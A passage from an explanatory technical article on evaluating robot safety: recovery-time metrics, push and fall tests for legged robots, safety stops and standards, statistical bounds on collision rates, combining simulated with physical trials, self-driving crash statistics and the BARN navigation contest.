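| Within 5° of upright | 0.15 s | 0.58 s |
| Within 2° of upright | 1.14 s | 1.55 s |

The longest of these recovery times is ten times the shortest, although the motion is identical. The shortest clearly makes the recovery look faster than it was, because a third of a second later the robot is leaning 6 degrees the other way.

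Starting the clock when the push begins adds 0.2 seconds to every entry, which more than doubles the shortest time but adds only 13% to the longest. It also makes the formula give a false recovery time of zero if the hold period is shorter than the time the robot takes to tip out of the band, because the robot is still upright when the push begins.

Sensor noise makes recoveries look slower on hardware than in simulation. Suppose a physical robot takes 100 tilt readings a second, each with an independent random error whose standard deviation is a third of $\varepsilon$. Even if the robot stands perfectly still, about a quarter of one-second holds will contain a reading outside the band, which restarts the hold. As with near misses, a fair comparison requires applying the same noise and smoothing to the simulated readings.

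### Balance, falls, stuck robots and safety stops

People use "recovery" for at least four different things, each with its own clock.

| Recovery | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Regaining balance | The push ends | The body is upright and steady |
| Getting up | A part other than the feet touches the ground | The robot stands steadily at its normal height |
| Getting free when stuck | The robot last made progress | It is moving along its route again |
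| Resuming after a safety stop | The safety controller orders the stop | The robot is back at its task |

The start of the recovery time is hardest to identify for a stuck robot, because nobody can tell that it is stuck until some time has passed. A program might flag a robot as stuck when it has moved less than 10 centimetres in 10 seconds. If recovery is timed from the flag, every recovery time is 10 seconds too short, and a robot that frees itself after 8 seconds is not counted as stuck.

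Much of the delay after a safety stop may be unrelated to the robot. If a person has to press a reset button, the recovery time depends mainly on how far away that person is. The hold period also matters here, because a robot that restarts and immediately stops again for the same obstacle hasn't recovered.

A single push can produce several recovery times. A robot that falls while carrying a parcel never regains its balance, but it might get up in 3 seconds and return to its route 20 seconds after that. A single average over falls and stumbles would depend mostly on the number of falls, so it makes sense to report each stage of recovery separately.

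### Robots that never recover

A robot that falls and stays down has no recovery time, so averaging only the recoveries can make the worse controller look better. Suppose a tester gives two balance controllers the same ten pushes. Controller A falls twice and recovers from the other eight pushes in 1.2 seconds on average. Controller B recovers from all ten but takes 1.6 seconds on average, so its mean recovery time is worse even though it never falls.

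The averages for A and B also cover different sets of pushes. A probably fell after the hardest two, which may also be the ones B took longest to recover from. If B took 2.0 and 2.2 seconds on those, it averaged about 1.48 seconds on the other eight, so part of A's apparent speed came from leaving the hardest pushes out of its average.

A recovery curve avoids this by showing the share of all pushes from which the robot recovered within a given time. These curves use one set of recovery times that fits the averages above.

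| Time after the push | A has recovered | B has recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 30% | 0% |
| 1.5 s | 70% | 50% |
| 2.0 s | 80% | 90% |
| 2.5 s | 80% | 100% |
| 5.0 s | 80% | 100% |

A recovers faster than B when it recovers, but B recovers more often. The curves show both differences, while the mean recovery time alone does not show the falls.

If a benchmark needs a single number, the tester can use a mean capped at a time limit $L$, with every failure counted as $L$. This equals the area above the recovery curve $R(t)$ up to the limit:

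$$\bar T_L = \int_0^L \bigl(1 - R(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

With a 5-second limit, A averages 1.96 seconds and B still averages 1.6, so B wins. With a 3-second limit, A averages 1.56 seconds and wins narrowly. They tie when the limit is 3.2 seconds. The limit therefore acts as the penalty for a fall, and a tester who sets it after seeing the results can choose the winner. A defensible limit would be at least as long as a fallen robot takes to get back to work, including the time for any human help.

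Some trials end before anyone knows the outcome, such as when the recording stops while the robot is still staggering. Statisticians call such a recovery time censored. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to draw a curve from incomplete data, assumes that robots with censored times would have recovered at the same rate as those still under observation. That assumption is wrong for a robot that has fallen. If the tester marks A's two falls as censored, and both came before its first recovery, A's curve reaches 100% and its mean is 1.2 seconds again. To prevent this, the tester has to keep the falls in the denominator until the end.

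### Pushing a robot in simulation and on hardware

The simplest simulated push is a sudden change in velocity. Between one time step and the next, the program adds perhaps 0.5 metres per second to the speed of the robot's body. Another method applies a force for a set time. One equation connects the two:

$$J = F\,\Delta t = m\,\Delta v$$

where $J$ is the impulse, the total momentum that the push delivers. For a 40-kilogram robot, a change of 0.5 metres per second takes 20 newton-seconds, or 100 newtons for 0.2 seconds. The robot may still respond differently to each method, because it can start to take a step during a push of 0.2 seconds but not during a change that takes no time.

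*HiFAR* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pushed a simulated Booster T1, a humanoid 118 centimetres tall, while it was getting up off the floor. Each push began 0.8 seconds into the attempt and lasted 0.2 seconds. When the robot started face down, it got up in 90% of runs with a sideways push of 200 newtons, but in only 10% with 250 newtons. If physical pushes vary in strength by a quarter, the robot could go from usually succeeding to usually failing.

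*Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual ways to disturb a legged robot, which include pushing by hand, kicking, dragging with a rope, poking with a hockey stick and throwing a yoga ball. A pendulum is more repeatable than these methods, but its speed depends on how far it drops. It has to fall about 0.87 metres to reach 4.1 metres per second, and more than 5 metres to reach 10 metres per second.

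Weng and colleagues instead used a machine from injury research that drives a 6.4-kilogram ram with compressed air. Its peak speed was repeatable to within 0.1 metres per second. They hit the humanoid Digit from the front 36 times as it walked on the spot under three controllers. The best controller, in their assessment, withstood a momentum of 26.4 kilogram-metres per second, about the same as an average straight punch from an Olympic boxer.

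A harder hit didn't always have a worse result. The maker's own controller for Digit failed at 3.89 metres per second but survived a hit at 4.23. The momentum of that hit was 27.1, higher than the figure for the controller that Weng and colleagues rated best. Another controller kept Digit up at 3.214 metres per second but let it fall at 3.216. The hardest hit a robot has survived is therefore a poor measure of its balance. Repeating each strength several times and reporting the share of falls would be more informative.

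The researchers argue for reporting the ram's momentum rather than its force, because the force also depends on the robot. The ram slowed down faster against some controllers than others, so hits with the same momentum produced different forces for different lengths of time. The ram's incoming momentum is still an incomplete description, because the ram sometimes bounced back, which increased the momentum it delivered. A ram arriving at 4 metres per second delivers 25.6 newton-seconds if it stops dead and 28.8 if it rebounds at 0.5 metres per second.

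Several other details are hard to reproduce:

- The tester can't choose which foot is on the ground at the moment of impact, and Weng and colleagues argue that forcing a particular phase would be unfair.
- Simulated forces often keep pointing in the same direction while the robot's body turns underneath them, unlike a real ram or boot.
- Foam on the ram and the robot changes how quickly the force builds up.
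- A loose overhead tether kept Digit off the ground, so a "fall" depended partly on the operator's judgement.

A simulated ram with the same mass, measured speed and padding would match the laboratory test better than a preset force, because the force would come from the collision in both cases. The program should also vary when the ram hits during the robot's step.

The testing schedule can also bias the results. Weng and colleagues raised the pressure gradually and moved to the next controller after two falls in a row, to protect the robot. As a result, the three controllers received between 9 and 14 hits each, and the one that failed soonest received the fewest. Simple averages would therefore compare controllers that had faced different sets of hits.

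### Getting up after a fall

At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots whose final was in 2015, 26 of 46 trials included a fall. In 25 of those, the robot needed human help to recover, according to *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Four-legged robots improved sooner. By 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich had trained a policy in simulation that got the dog-sized ANYmal back on its feet within 5 seconds in over 97% of more than 100 physical tests.

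Getting up is harder to simulate than walking because the robot can push against the ground with almost any part of its body. He, Dong and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in two stages. The first policy had few limits on speed or motor force and learned to stand up in under a second, which they considered unsafe for a real robot. They slowed the motion to 8 seconds and trained another policy to follow it with strict limits, varied ground and random starting positions.

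On hardware, the G1 got up from its back and its front, on six kinds of terrain in total, including grass slopes. The manufacturer's built-in routine worked only from the back on flat ground. A benchmark that rewarded only speed would favor a violent one-second motion, at least in a simulator that ignores motor limits.

Chen and colleagues measure success rate and recovery time separately. Their physical T1 stood up from its back in all 20 attempts, taking 2.7 seconds on average, and from its front in all 20, taking 2.9 seconds. Ranking these times above the G1's 8 seconds would be unfair because the robots differ and the G1's slowness was deliberate.

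The T1 also succeeded every time in simulation under ordinary conditions. Comparing two perfect success rates can't show a reality gap, but comparing recovery times could, since a robot may take longer and still succeed. The simulated success rates varied only when Chen and colleagues made the conditions harsher.

| Simulated condition | Got up from its front | Got up from its back |
|---|---|---|
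| Very slippery floor (friction 0.1) | 0% | 90% |
| Motors limited to 75% of normal torque | 100% | 60% |
| Torso mass doubled | 100% | 0% |

Neither starting position is easier in general. On the slippery floor, the robot failed to get up only when it started on its front, and with the heavy torso, only when it started on its back. If a robot usually falls forward in use, an average over both positions could be far from its actual rate of getting up. The simulated starting positions should therefore include those the robot lands in after real falls.

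### Limiting the damage

A robot can get up after a fall only if the fall hasn't damaged it too badly. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) simulated many falls and recorded the contact forces on every part of a humanoid's body to find where it needs padding. The paper counted a fall whenever any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground.

Human falling techniques don't transfer directly to robots. People protect the head first and can accept a bruised arm, because skin and muscle absorb the impact and heal. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a commercial robot is rigid, and that a broken wrist or knee takes it out of service just as damage elsewhere would.

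Cutting motor torque to zero during a fall is a poor strategy. In tests on the G1 for *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), this produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several impacts above 400 newtons. Letting the ordinary walking policy run through the impact is also harmful. By comparison, the protective policy in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced peak joint torque by 78%, peak force within the joints by 67% and peak contact force by 68%.

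These figures describe loads on the robot and don't show what happens to a person it lands on. A robot could protect its own joints by landing on something soft, so a safety benchmark for shared spaces would also need to record where the robot lands and what it hits.

### When stopping makes the robot fall

For most wheeled robots, an emergency stop is the safest response to a fault. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can cause an accident. Mint reported in July 2026 that some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and quoted a safety engineer who warned that one could crush somebody if it lost power.

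Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit fell over when communication failed with a safety controller the company had added outside the robot. Agility later put a safety computer on board and added a "Category 1" stop. The Robot Report explains that this stop keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down. Agility still kept deployed robots behind physical barriers where their movement or balance could endanger workers.

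The controlled stop has to end in a posture the robot can hold without power. Agility's Digit 5, announced in September 2026, responds to people nearby by moving away, standing still or sitting down, according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026). Neura Robotics' founder told Mint that the company's 80-kilogram 4NE1 collapses onto itself if it can't regain its balance after a fault.

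A balancing robot is still a hazard while it is sitting down. If it needs 2 seconds to sit and a person approaches at 1.5 metres per second, it has to start while the person is at least 3 metres away. A robot that usually resumes work quickly may still be dangerous if it takes too long to sit, so testers should record both the time from the stop command to a stable posture and the time from permission to restart until the robot is back at work.

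Even a robot that can't topple may do damage when it shuts down. *Failing Gracefully* presents FailBench, a simulator that switches off motors, cuts power or disturbs sensors during a task. In one example, an arm's shoulder motor shuts down and the arm drops onto a table. FailBench records the resulting contacts and forces, but not how quickly the robot recovers. It lists wheeled robots and arms but no legged robots, for which a power cut is most dangerous because they can fall.

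### Standards for legged robots

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has not published a standard for push tests on legged robots. It opened a project on them, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots*, in June 2023, with Weng as technical contact, but the project's public page still showed no ballot in February 2026. The project aims to measure how well a robot can walk without falling over, which wouldn't necessarily include how long it takes to recover (ASTM International, 2023).

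Other test methods, such as the older ASTM tests for emergency-response robots developed with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), focus on crossing difficult ground. The RoboCupRescue Robot League's *RoboCupRescue 2021 Plans v2021J* (2021) drew on these tests for a competition that included legged-mobility tests over pallets and crates. EUROBENCH, a European Union project that began in 2018, developed shared test facilities and performance measures for humanoids and exoskeletons.

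The first international performance standard for legged robots appeared in 2026. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports that it covers humanoids and robot dogs and tests them on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard should make walking ability easier to compare, but meeting a performance standard doesn't show that a robot is safe around people.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

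The new standard was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO (2025). By June 2026, ISO had begun consultation on a committee draft. The standard covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, but not household robots.

ZDNet Korea (2026), in *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*, reported that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade group A3, expected the ISO safety standard for balancing industrial robots to be published around May 2028. Mint's report in July 2026 also gave mid-2028. Until then, manufacturers have only a draft to work from.

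## How much testing a safety rate needs

Physical safety tests are usually short, so it is hard to tell whether a robot that had no accidents is safe or was just lucky. In the shield test by Corsi and colleagues, for example, the shielded robot had no collisions in 18 physical episodes. Statistics can give the highest collision rate that is reasonably compatible with this record, but they can't prove that the robot is safe.

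### No collisions in n episodes

Suppose every episode has the same probability $p$ of a collision, and no episode affects another. The chance of $n$ episodes in a row without a collision is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

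| Episodes, all without a collision | Upper bound on the collision rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shielded robot could therefore have a true collision rate of up to about 15%. It may be far safer, but 18 episodes are too few to show it. A robot that collides in 5% of episodes would still complete 18 episodes without a collision 40% of the time.

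A single collision in 30 episodes raises the upper bound on the collision rate from 9.5% to about 15%, the same bound as for 18 episodes with no collisions.

### Did the shield make a difference?

Without the shield, the robot apparently collided in 5 of 18 episodes. Corsi and colleagues give only a percentage for this version, which would also fit 10 of 36.

Assuming 18 episodes for each version, Fisher's exact test takes the five collisions as given and asks how often chance alone would split them this unevenly. If the shield made no difference, the probability that all five would fall in the unshielded group is

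$$\frac{18}{36}\cdot\frac{17}{35}\cdot\frac{16}{34}\cdot\frac{15}{33}\cdot\frac{14}{32} = \frac{1}{44}$$

The opposite result, with all five collisions in the shielded group, is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 1/22, or about 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With four unshielded collisions instead of five, the p-value would have been 0.10.

Fisher's test also assumes that the two sets of episodes are independent. Corsi and colleagues don't say whether they paired the episodes, for example by running both versions from the same starting positions. If they did, the right test would count only the pairs in which one version collided and the other didn't. In all five such pairs, the version without the shield would be the one that collided. If the shield made no difference, the probability that the same version collided in all five would be 1/16, or about 0.06.

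The physical test alone is therefore borderline evidence that the shield prevents collisions. The simulated tests support it, since the shield eliminated every violation there. But a shield can help without making collisions rare, and the upper bound on the shielded robot's collision rate is still 15%.

### Rates per hour

For a robot that works continuously, a rate per hour is often more useful. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ of about $3/T$.

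Showing that a robot has fewer than one collision per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a collision. That is 125 days of continuous running for one robot, or about 12 days for ten robots with the same software in similar surroundings. One collision raises the total to about 4,700 hours, and two raise it to about 6,300.

A robot that is safer than required can easily fail this test. One that averages a collision every 2,000 hours, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a collision. At one collision per 10,000 hours, the chance is 74%. Testers should therefore plan for more than the minimum number of hours and decide in advance how they will extend the test if a collision occurs.

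### Why safety circuits can claim one failure in a million hours

Manufacturers claim much lower failure rates for the circuits that stop a robot. In *The dual aspects of robot safety*, a blog post for the robot maker Universal Robots, Brandt (2023) explains that most industrial applications require fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that could leave the safety function unable to protect people. This limit corresponds to Performance Level d in ISO 13849-1 and Safety Integrity Level 2 in IEC 61508.

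Demonstrating such a rate by running one robot would take 3 million hours, or more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of each sensor, relay and processor, which they get from tests on many copies or from field records. They work out which failures would be dangerous and combine the rates according to the circuit's layout. For example, a circuit with two independent channels can still stop the robot after one channel fails, and it can include a self-check that reveals the fault before the other channel fails.

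When several devices all have to work, their failure rates add. Suppose a laser scanner has a dangerous failure rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ per hour and the robot's stop circuit has a rate of $3\times10^{-7}$. Their total of $8\times10^{-7}$ is within the limit, but an extra relay with a rate of $4\times10^{-7}$ would raise it to $1.2\times10^{-6}$, which is over the limit. Brandt stresses that the limit applies to the whole safety function, including external equipment.

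These figures cover hardware faults and leave out a policy's misjudgements. If a robot mistakes a glass wall for open floor, every component may be working, so the collision doesn't count as a dangerous failure of the stop circuit. A robot can have a stop circuit rated at $10^{-6}$ failures per hour and still collide every 100 hours. The figures also leave out cases where people disable the protection. Brandt warns that a robot that stops at every minor disturbance gives workers a reason to bypass its safety function.

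Corsi and colleagues similarly argue for verifying part of a policy mathematically, because testing "five nines" reliability directly is infeasible. If "five nines" means success in 99.999% of episodes, demonstrating it would take 300,000 episodes without a failure. Their certificate also depends on correct sensor readings.

### When the simple formulas don't apply

The bounds assume that every episode adds independent evidence. If a tester runs ten episodes in each of three rooms, and the robot does the same thing every time in a given room, the test gives only three independent results. The upper bound is then 63% instead of 9.5%.

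Repeated runs of a scene usually differ somewhat. A common correction divides the number of episodes by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per scene and $\rho$ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar runs of the same scene are. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the 30 episodes count as about eight independent ones, and the bound is about 31%.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in one test of a robot arm by averaging five attempts with each object into a single score. Their 60 results therefore represent 300 physical attempts.

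The formulas also don't apply when the software changes between runs, because each version has its own collision rate. If ten successive versions each complete 30 episodes without a collision, the bound for the latest is still 9.5%. Pooling all 300 episodes would give a bound of 1%, but only for the average rate across the ten versions, and the latest could have the highest rate of them all.

Another mistake is to keep testing until the results look good. Suppose a robot collides in 10% of episodes, and after each collision its developers make a small change and restart the count of collision-free episodes. If none of the changes helps, the robot has only a 4% chance of completing a given run of 30 episodes without a collision. But the developers will eventually see 30 collision-free episodes in a row, on average after about 226 episodes. If they report only those 30, they will claim a collision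 rate below 9.5% for a robot whose rate is 10%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of episodes in advance and report them all. Testers who want to stop early can use a method based on betting. To rule out a collision rate of 10% or more, for example, they start with an imaginary £1. Before each episode they bet half their money that there will be no collision, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 10%. Each episode without a collision multiplies their money by 1.056, and each collision halves it.

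If the true collision rate is 10% or more, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. The testers can therefore check after every episode and stop as soon as the money reaches £20. Reaching it takes 56 episodes without a collision, or 70 if one of them contains a collision. A fixed test needs only 29 episodes, but it fails at the first collision.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses betting to estimate physical performance with help from simulators. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends the approach to estimates that remain valid no matter when the tester stops.

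### Combining many simulated runs with a few physical ones

Running more simulated episodes makes the simulated rate more precise but doesn't by itself improve the estimate of the physical rate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) first matched its simulated episodes to the physical ones, which left wide confidence intervals. It then ran each policy from 200 random starting states in simulation, which narrowed the intervals for the simulated results, while the number of physical trials stayed the same.

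Prediction-powered inference uses physical runs to correct the simulated rate. The tester recreates each of $n$ physical episodes in the simulator, then runs $N$ more simulated episodes from the same range of situations. If $Y$ is the physical result and $f$ the simulated one, each 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimated physical collision rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

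The first term is the collision rate in the extra simulated episodes. The second, called the rectifier, is the average amount by which the simulator understated collisions in the paired episodes.

Suppose 50 paired episodes give these results:

| | Collision in the simulator | No collision in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Collision on hardware | 4 | 3 |
| No collision on hardware | 1 | 42 |

The physical robot collided in 14% of episodes and the simulated one in 10%, so the rectifier, which is the difference between them, is 4 percentage points. If the simulated robot collides in 8% of 1,000 extra episodes, adding the rectifier gives a combined estimate of 12%. Its standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the physical runs alone. Reaching the same precision without a simulator would take about 73 physical episodes instead of 50.

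The gain depends on the simulator predicting which episodes end in a collision. The variance of the rectifier's differences is

$$\text{Var}(Y-f) = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(f) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)$$

If the simulated and physical results are uncorrelated, the last term is zero, and subtracting $f$ only adds noise. In the example, the standard error would rise to 6.5 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. Some versions of the method reduce the simulator's weight as the correlation falls, so with no correlation they are as precise as physical testing alone.

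Badithela and colleagues tested a version of this called SureSim on a Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used two policies, π0 and a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise. They compared SureSim with a standard interval from physical trials alone, using 60 paired trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulated ones. They scored partial and full task success, not collisions.

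| Policy | Correlation between simulated and physical scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The two π0 tests differed only in whether they included a fourth starting position, which was harder both in the simulator and on the robot. Without that position, the correlation disappeared. The simulator evidently reproduced the difference in difficulty between positions, but couldn't predict which objects π0 would drop from the easy ones.

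Badithela and colleagues put considerable work into matching the pairs to get these results. They used the same random seed in both settings and compared each physical trial with the average of 20 simulated ones that started from slightly different positions. The savings levelled off as they added simulated trials. For π0 with four starting positions, about 500 extra trials gave nearly all of the benefit.

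When collisions are rare, the number of physical trials still limits how precisely their rate can be estimated. If the simulator and the robot agree in all 30 paired episodes, with no collision in either, the robot could still collide in up to 9.5% of episodes that look safe in simulation. A million extra simulated runs wouldn't reduce that figure. *Beyond Binary Success*, a 2026 robot-handling benchmark, therefore assigns about 90% of the error its confidence interval allows to the rectifier and 10% to the simulated average.

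Other methods relax some of these requirements. *X4Val* (2026) trains a model on a few physical results and a large amount of simulated or older data, which doesn't have to match particular physical trials. Simpler methods called control variates adjust the physical average using paired simulator results. Badithela and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals from one such method can be too narrow in small samples. When they used one simulator setting in place of the real world, its intervals missed the true value more often as they added simulated runs.

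### Searching the simulator for failures

Random simulated episodes may never include the most dangerous situations. If a robot collides only when somebody steps out at the wrong moment on a slippery floor, thousands of random runs could miss that collision.

A search program looks for such cases directly. It runs an episode, records the lowest safety margin, and changes conditions such as the floor's friction or the pedestrian's timing. It keeps the changes that reduce the margin and repeats until the robot collides. Engineers can then replay the episode, find the cause, and check whether the same thing happens on the physical robot, since some failures will turn out to be errors in the simulator.

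The number of failures a search finds mostly reflects how well the search works, so it doesn't give a collision rate. If 200 out of 1,000 searched episodes end in a collision, a longer search might find hundreds more collisions around the same weakness without the robot being any less safe.

Importance sampling can convert the results into a rate if the tester knows how likely each situation is in normal use, $p(x)$, and in the search, $q(x)$:

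$$\hat P(\text{collision}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. If the search chose each of the 200 collision situations 2,000 times as often as it occurs in normal use, the estimated rate is 0.2 divided by 2,000, or one collision in 10,000 episodes.

In practice, both probabilities are hard to obtain. A search that keeps adapting has no simple $q(x)$, and nobody knows exactly how often a slippery floor coincides with an inattentive pedestrian. Badithela and colleagues note that errors in modelling the real distribution of situations can bias such estimates for self-driving cars. The estimate also leaves out any type of failure that the search never finds.

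Crash rates and newly discovered failures have different uses. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation and track tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver, which shows that it is far from ready for public roads. The tests also revealed several previously unknown unsafe scenarios, which help its developers decide what to fix.

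The same caution applies to scenarios chosen by hand. In *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the self-driving car company Waymo tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. The software avoided 75% of the collisions, compared with 62.5% for a model of a human driver who is always attentive. Because the test included only fatal crashes, neither percentage can be converted into crashes per mile.

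### What hundreds of millions of miles can show

Testing the rate of a very rare event takes an enormous amount of driving, as RAND's 2016 report on self-driving cars, *Driving to Safety*, showed for deaths on US roads. Human drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

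Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and says this still isn't enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

The rates of more frequent events take fewer miles to measure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises earlier comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. At 7.1 million miles, researchers found that Waymo had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. At 56.7 million, they could divide the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

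Waymo's current figures show 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The published 95% reduction implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate, so the small number of crashes doesn't undermine the conclusion that Waymo's rate is lower.

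These totals combine many versions of Waymo's software. The company argues that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each, and that recent versions account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown. It relies on a separate assessment to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. The fleet's crash rate, though strong evidence about past driving, is therefore weaker evidence about the next update.

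An independent preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the overall result. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

Much of the work went into deciding what counted as a crash. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report minor accidents. The researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies in the sample, only 22% of the 736 incidents definitely or possibly met this standard. Counting every reported contact would have made the cars look far more dangerous.

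The Waymo result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Splitting the data by city leaves much less for each comparison. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because US companies don't have to publish their mileage nationally and most of Waymo's competitors release little or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show which one crashes least often.

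## Does simulation predict physical safety? Tests run in both

A developer might use a simulator to predict how often a robot will collide, which of several policies will collide least, or what kinds of accident to expect. A simulator can predict one of these accurately and the others poorly. Suppose three policies have these collision rates in two simulators and on a physical robot.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Physical robot |
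|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2.0% | 23% | 20% |
| Policy 2 | 2.2% | 22% | 22% |
| Policy 3 | 2.4% | 21% | 24% |

Simulator A ranks the policies correctly but understates every rate by a factor of ten. It would be useful for choosing a policy, but relying on it to decide whether that policy is safe enough to release would be dangerous. Simulator B is within three percentage points on every policy, but the policy that does best in it does worst on the physical robot. The rates also don't show what the robot hit. If the simulated robot bumps into chairs and the physical one into glass doors, even a simulator whose rates matched the physical robot's exactly would lead its users to fix the wrong problem.

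### A contest held in simulation and on hardware

The BARN Challenge (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) is an annual contest that began in 2022. Every team writes navigation software for the same machine, a small wheeled robot called a Jackal, which has a laser scanner and a top speed of 2 metres per second. The teams first compete in a simulator, and the organisers invite the best to run their software on a physical Jackal in three courses built from cardboard boxes. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest, and the organisers have published a report under the same title after each later one.

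The simulated round uses 50 courses that the teams haven't seen, each 5 metres square, with ten runs per course. A run on course $i$ scores

$$s_i = \mathbb{1}_i \times \frac{T^*_i}{\text{clip}(T_i,\ 2T^*_i,\ 8T^*_i)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise, $T_i$ is the time it took, and $T^*_i$ is the time the shortest path would take at top speed. The clip function replaces any time below $2T^*_i$ with $2T^*_i$ and any time above $8T^*_i$ with $8T^*_i$.

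On a 10-metre path, $T^*$ is 5 seconds. A robot that finishes in 10 seconds or less scores 0.5, the maximum. One that takes 20 seconds scores 0.25, and one that takes 40 seconds or longer scores 0.125. A robot that collides or gets stuck scores 0. In 2022 and 2023 the lower limit was $4T^*$, so the maximum score was 0.25.

The score mixes speed with safety, but it still gives a minimum success rate. Since no run can score more than 0.5, a team that averages 0.4814 must have succeeded in at least 96.3% of its runs (0.4814/0.5). Collisions and stuck robots together can make up at most 3.7% of runs.

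### Success rates fell sharply on the physical robot

The three finalists in 2022 scored between 0.2200 and 0.2415 out of 0.25, so each had succeeded in at least 88% of its simulated runs. The organisers had planned to run the same software on the physical robot, but no team's system finished any trial there without a collision. The organisers then changed the rules to give each team 30 minutes to adjust its software before each course.

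The contest now includes a "cold trial", described in Xiao, Xu and colleagues' report on the 2026 contest. A team gets five minutes to set up, without access to the course, and then has to drive it without fine-tuning its software. Four teams had one cold trial on each of three courses, and one of the 12 trials succeeded. Each team had succeeded in at least 90% of its simulated runs. The 95% confidence interval for the cold-trial success rate is about 0.2% to 38%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap.

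Harder physical courses are a better explanation for part of the difference between simulated and physical results. The simulated courses range from nearly open to very dense, while the physical ones all leave only a few centimetres around the robot. In 2026 the organisers also made the physical courses longer and tighter. Successful runs took 84 to 183 seconds, compared with 27 to 40 seconds for the winning team in 2024. A fairer test would compare the physical results with only the densest simulated courses, but the organisers publish one average per team.

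Course length alone can't explain the worst result. The Brazilian team UFAM + INDT scored 0.4814 in simulation but had no successes in 2026. Even if a physical course were equivalent to ten simulated ones in a row, a robot with a 96.3% chance of getting through each would have a 69% chance of finishing.

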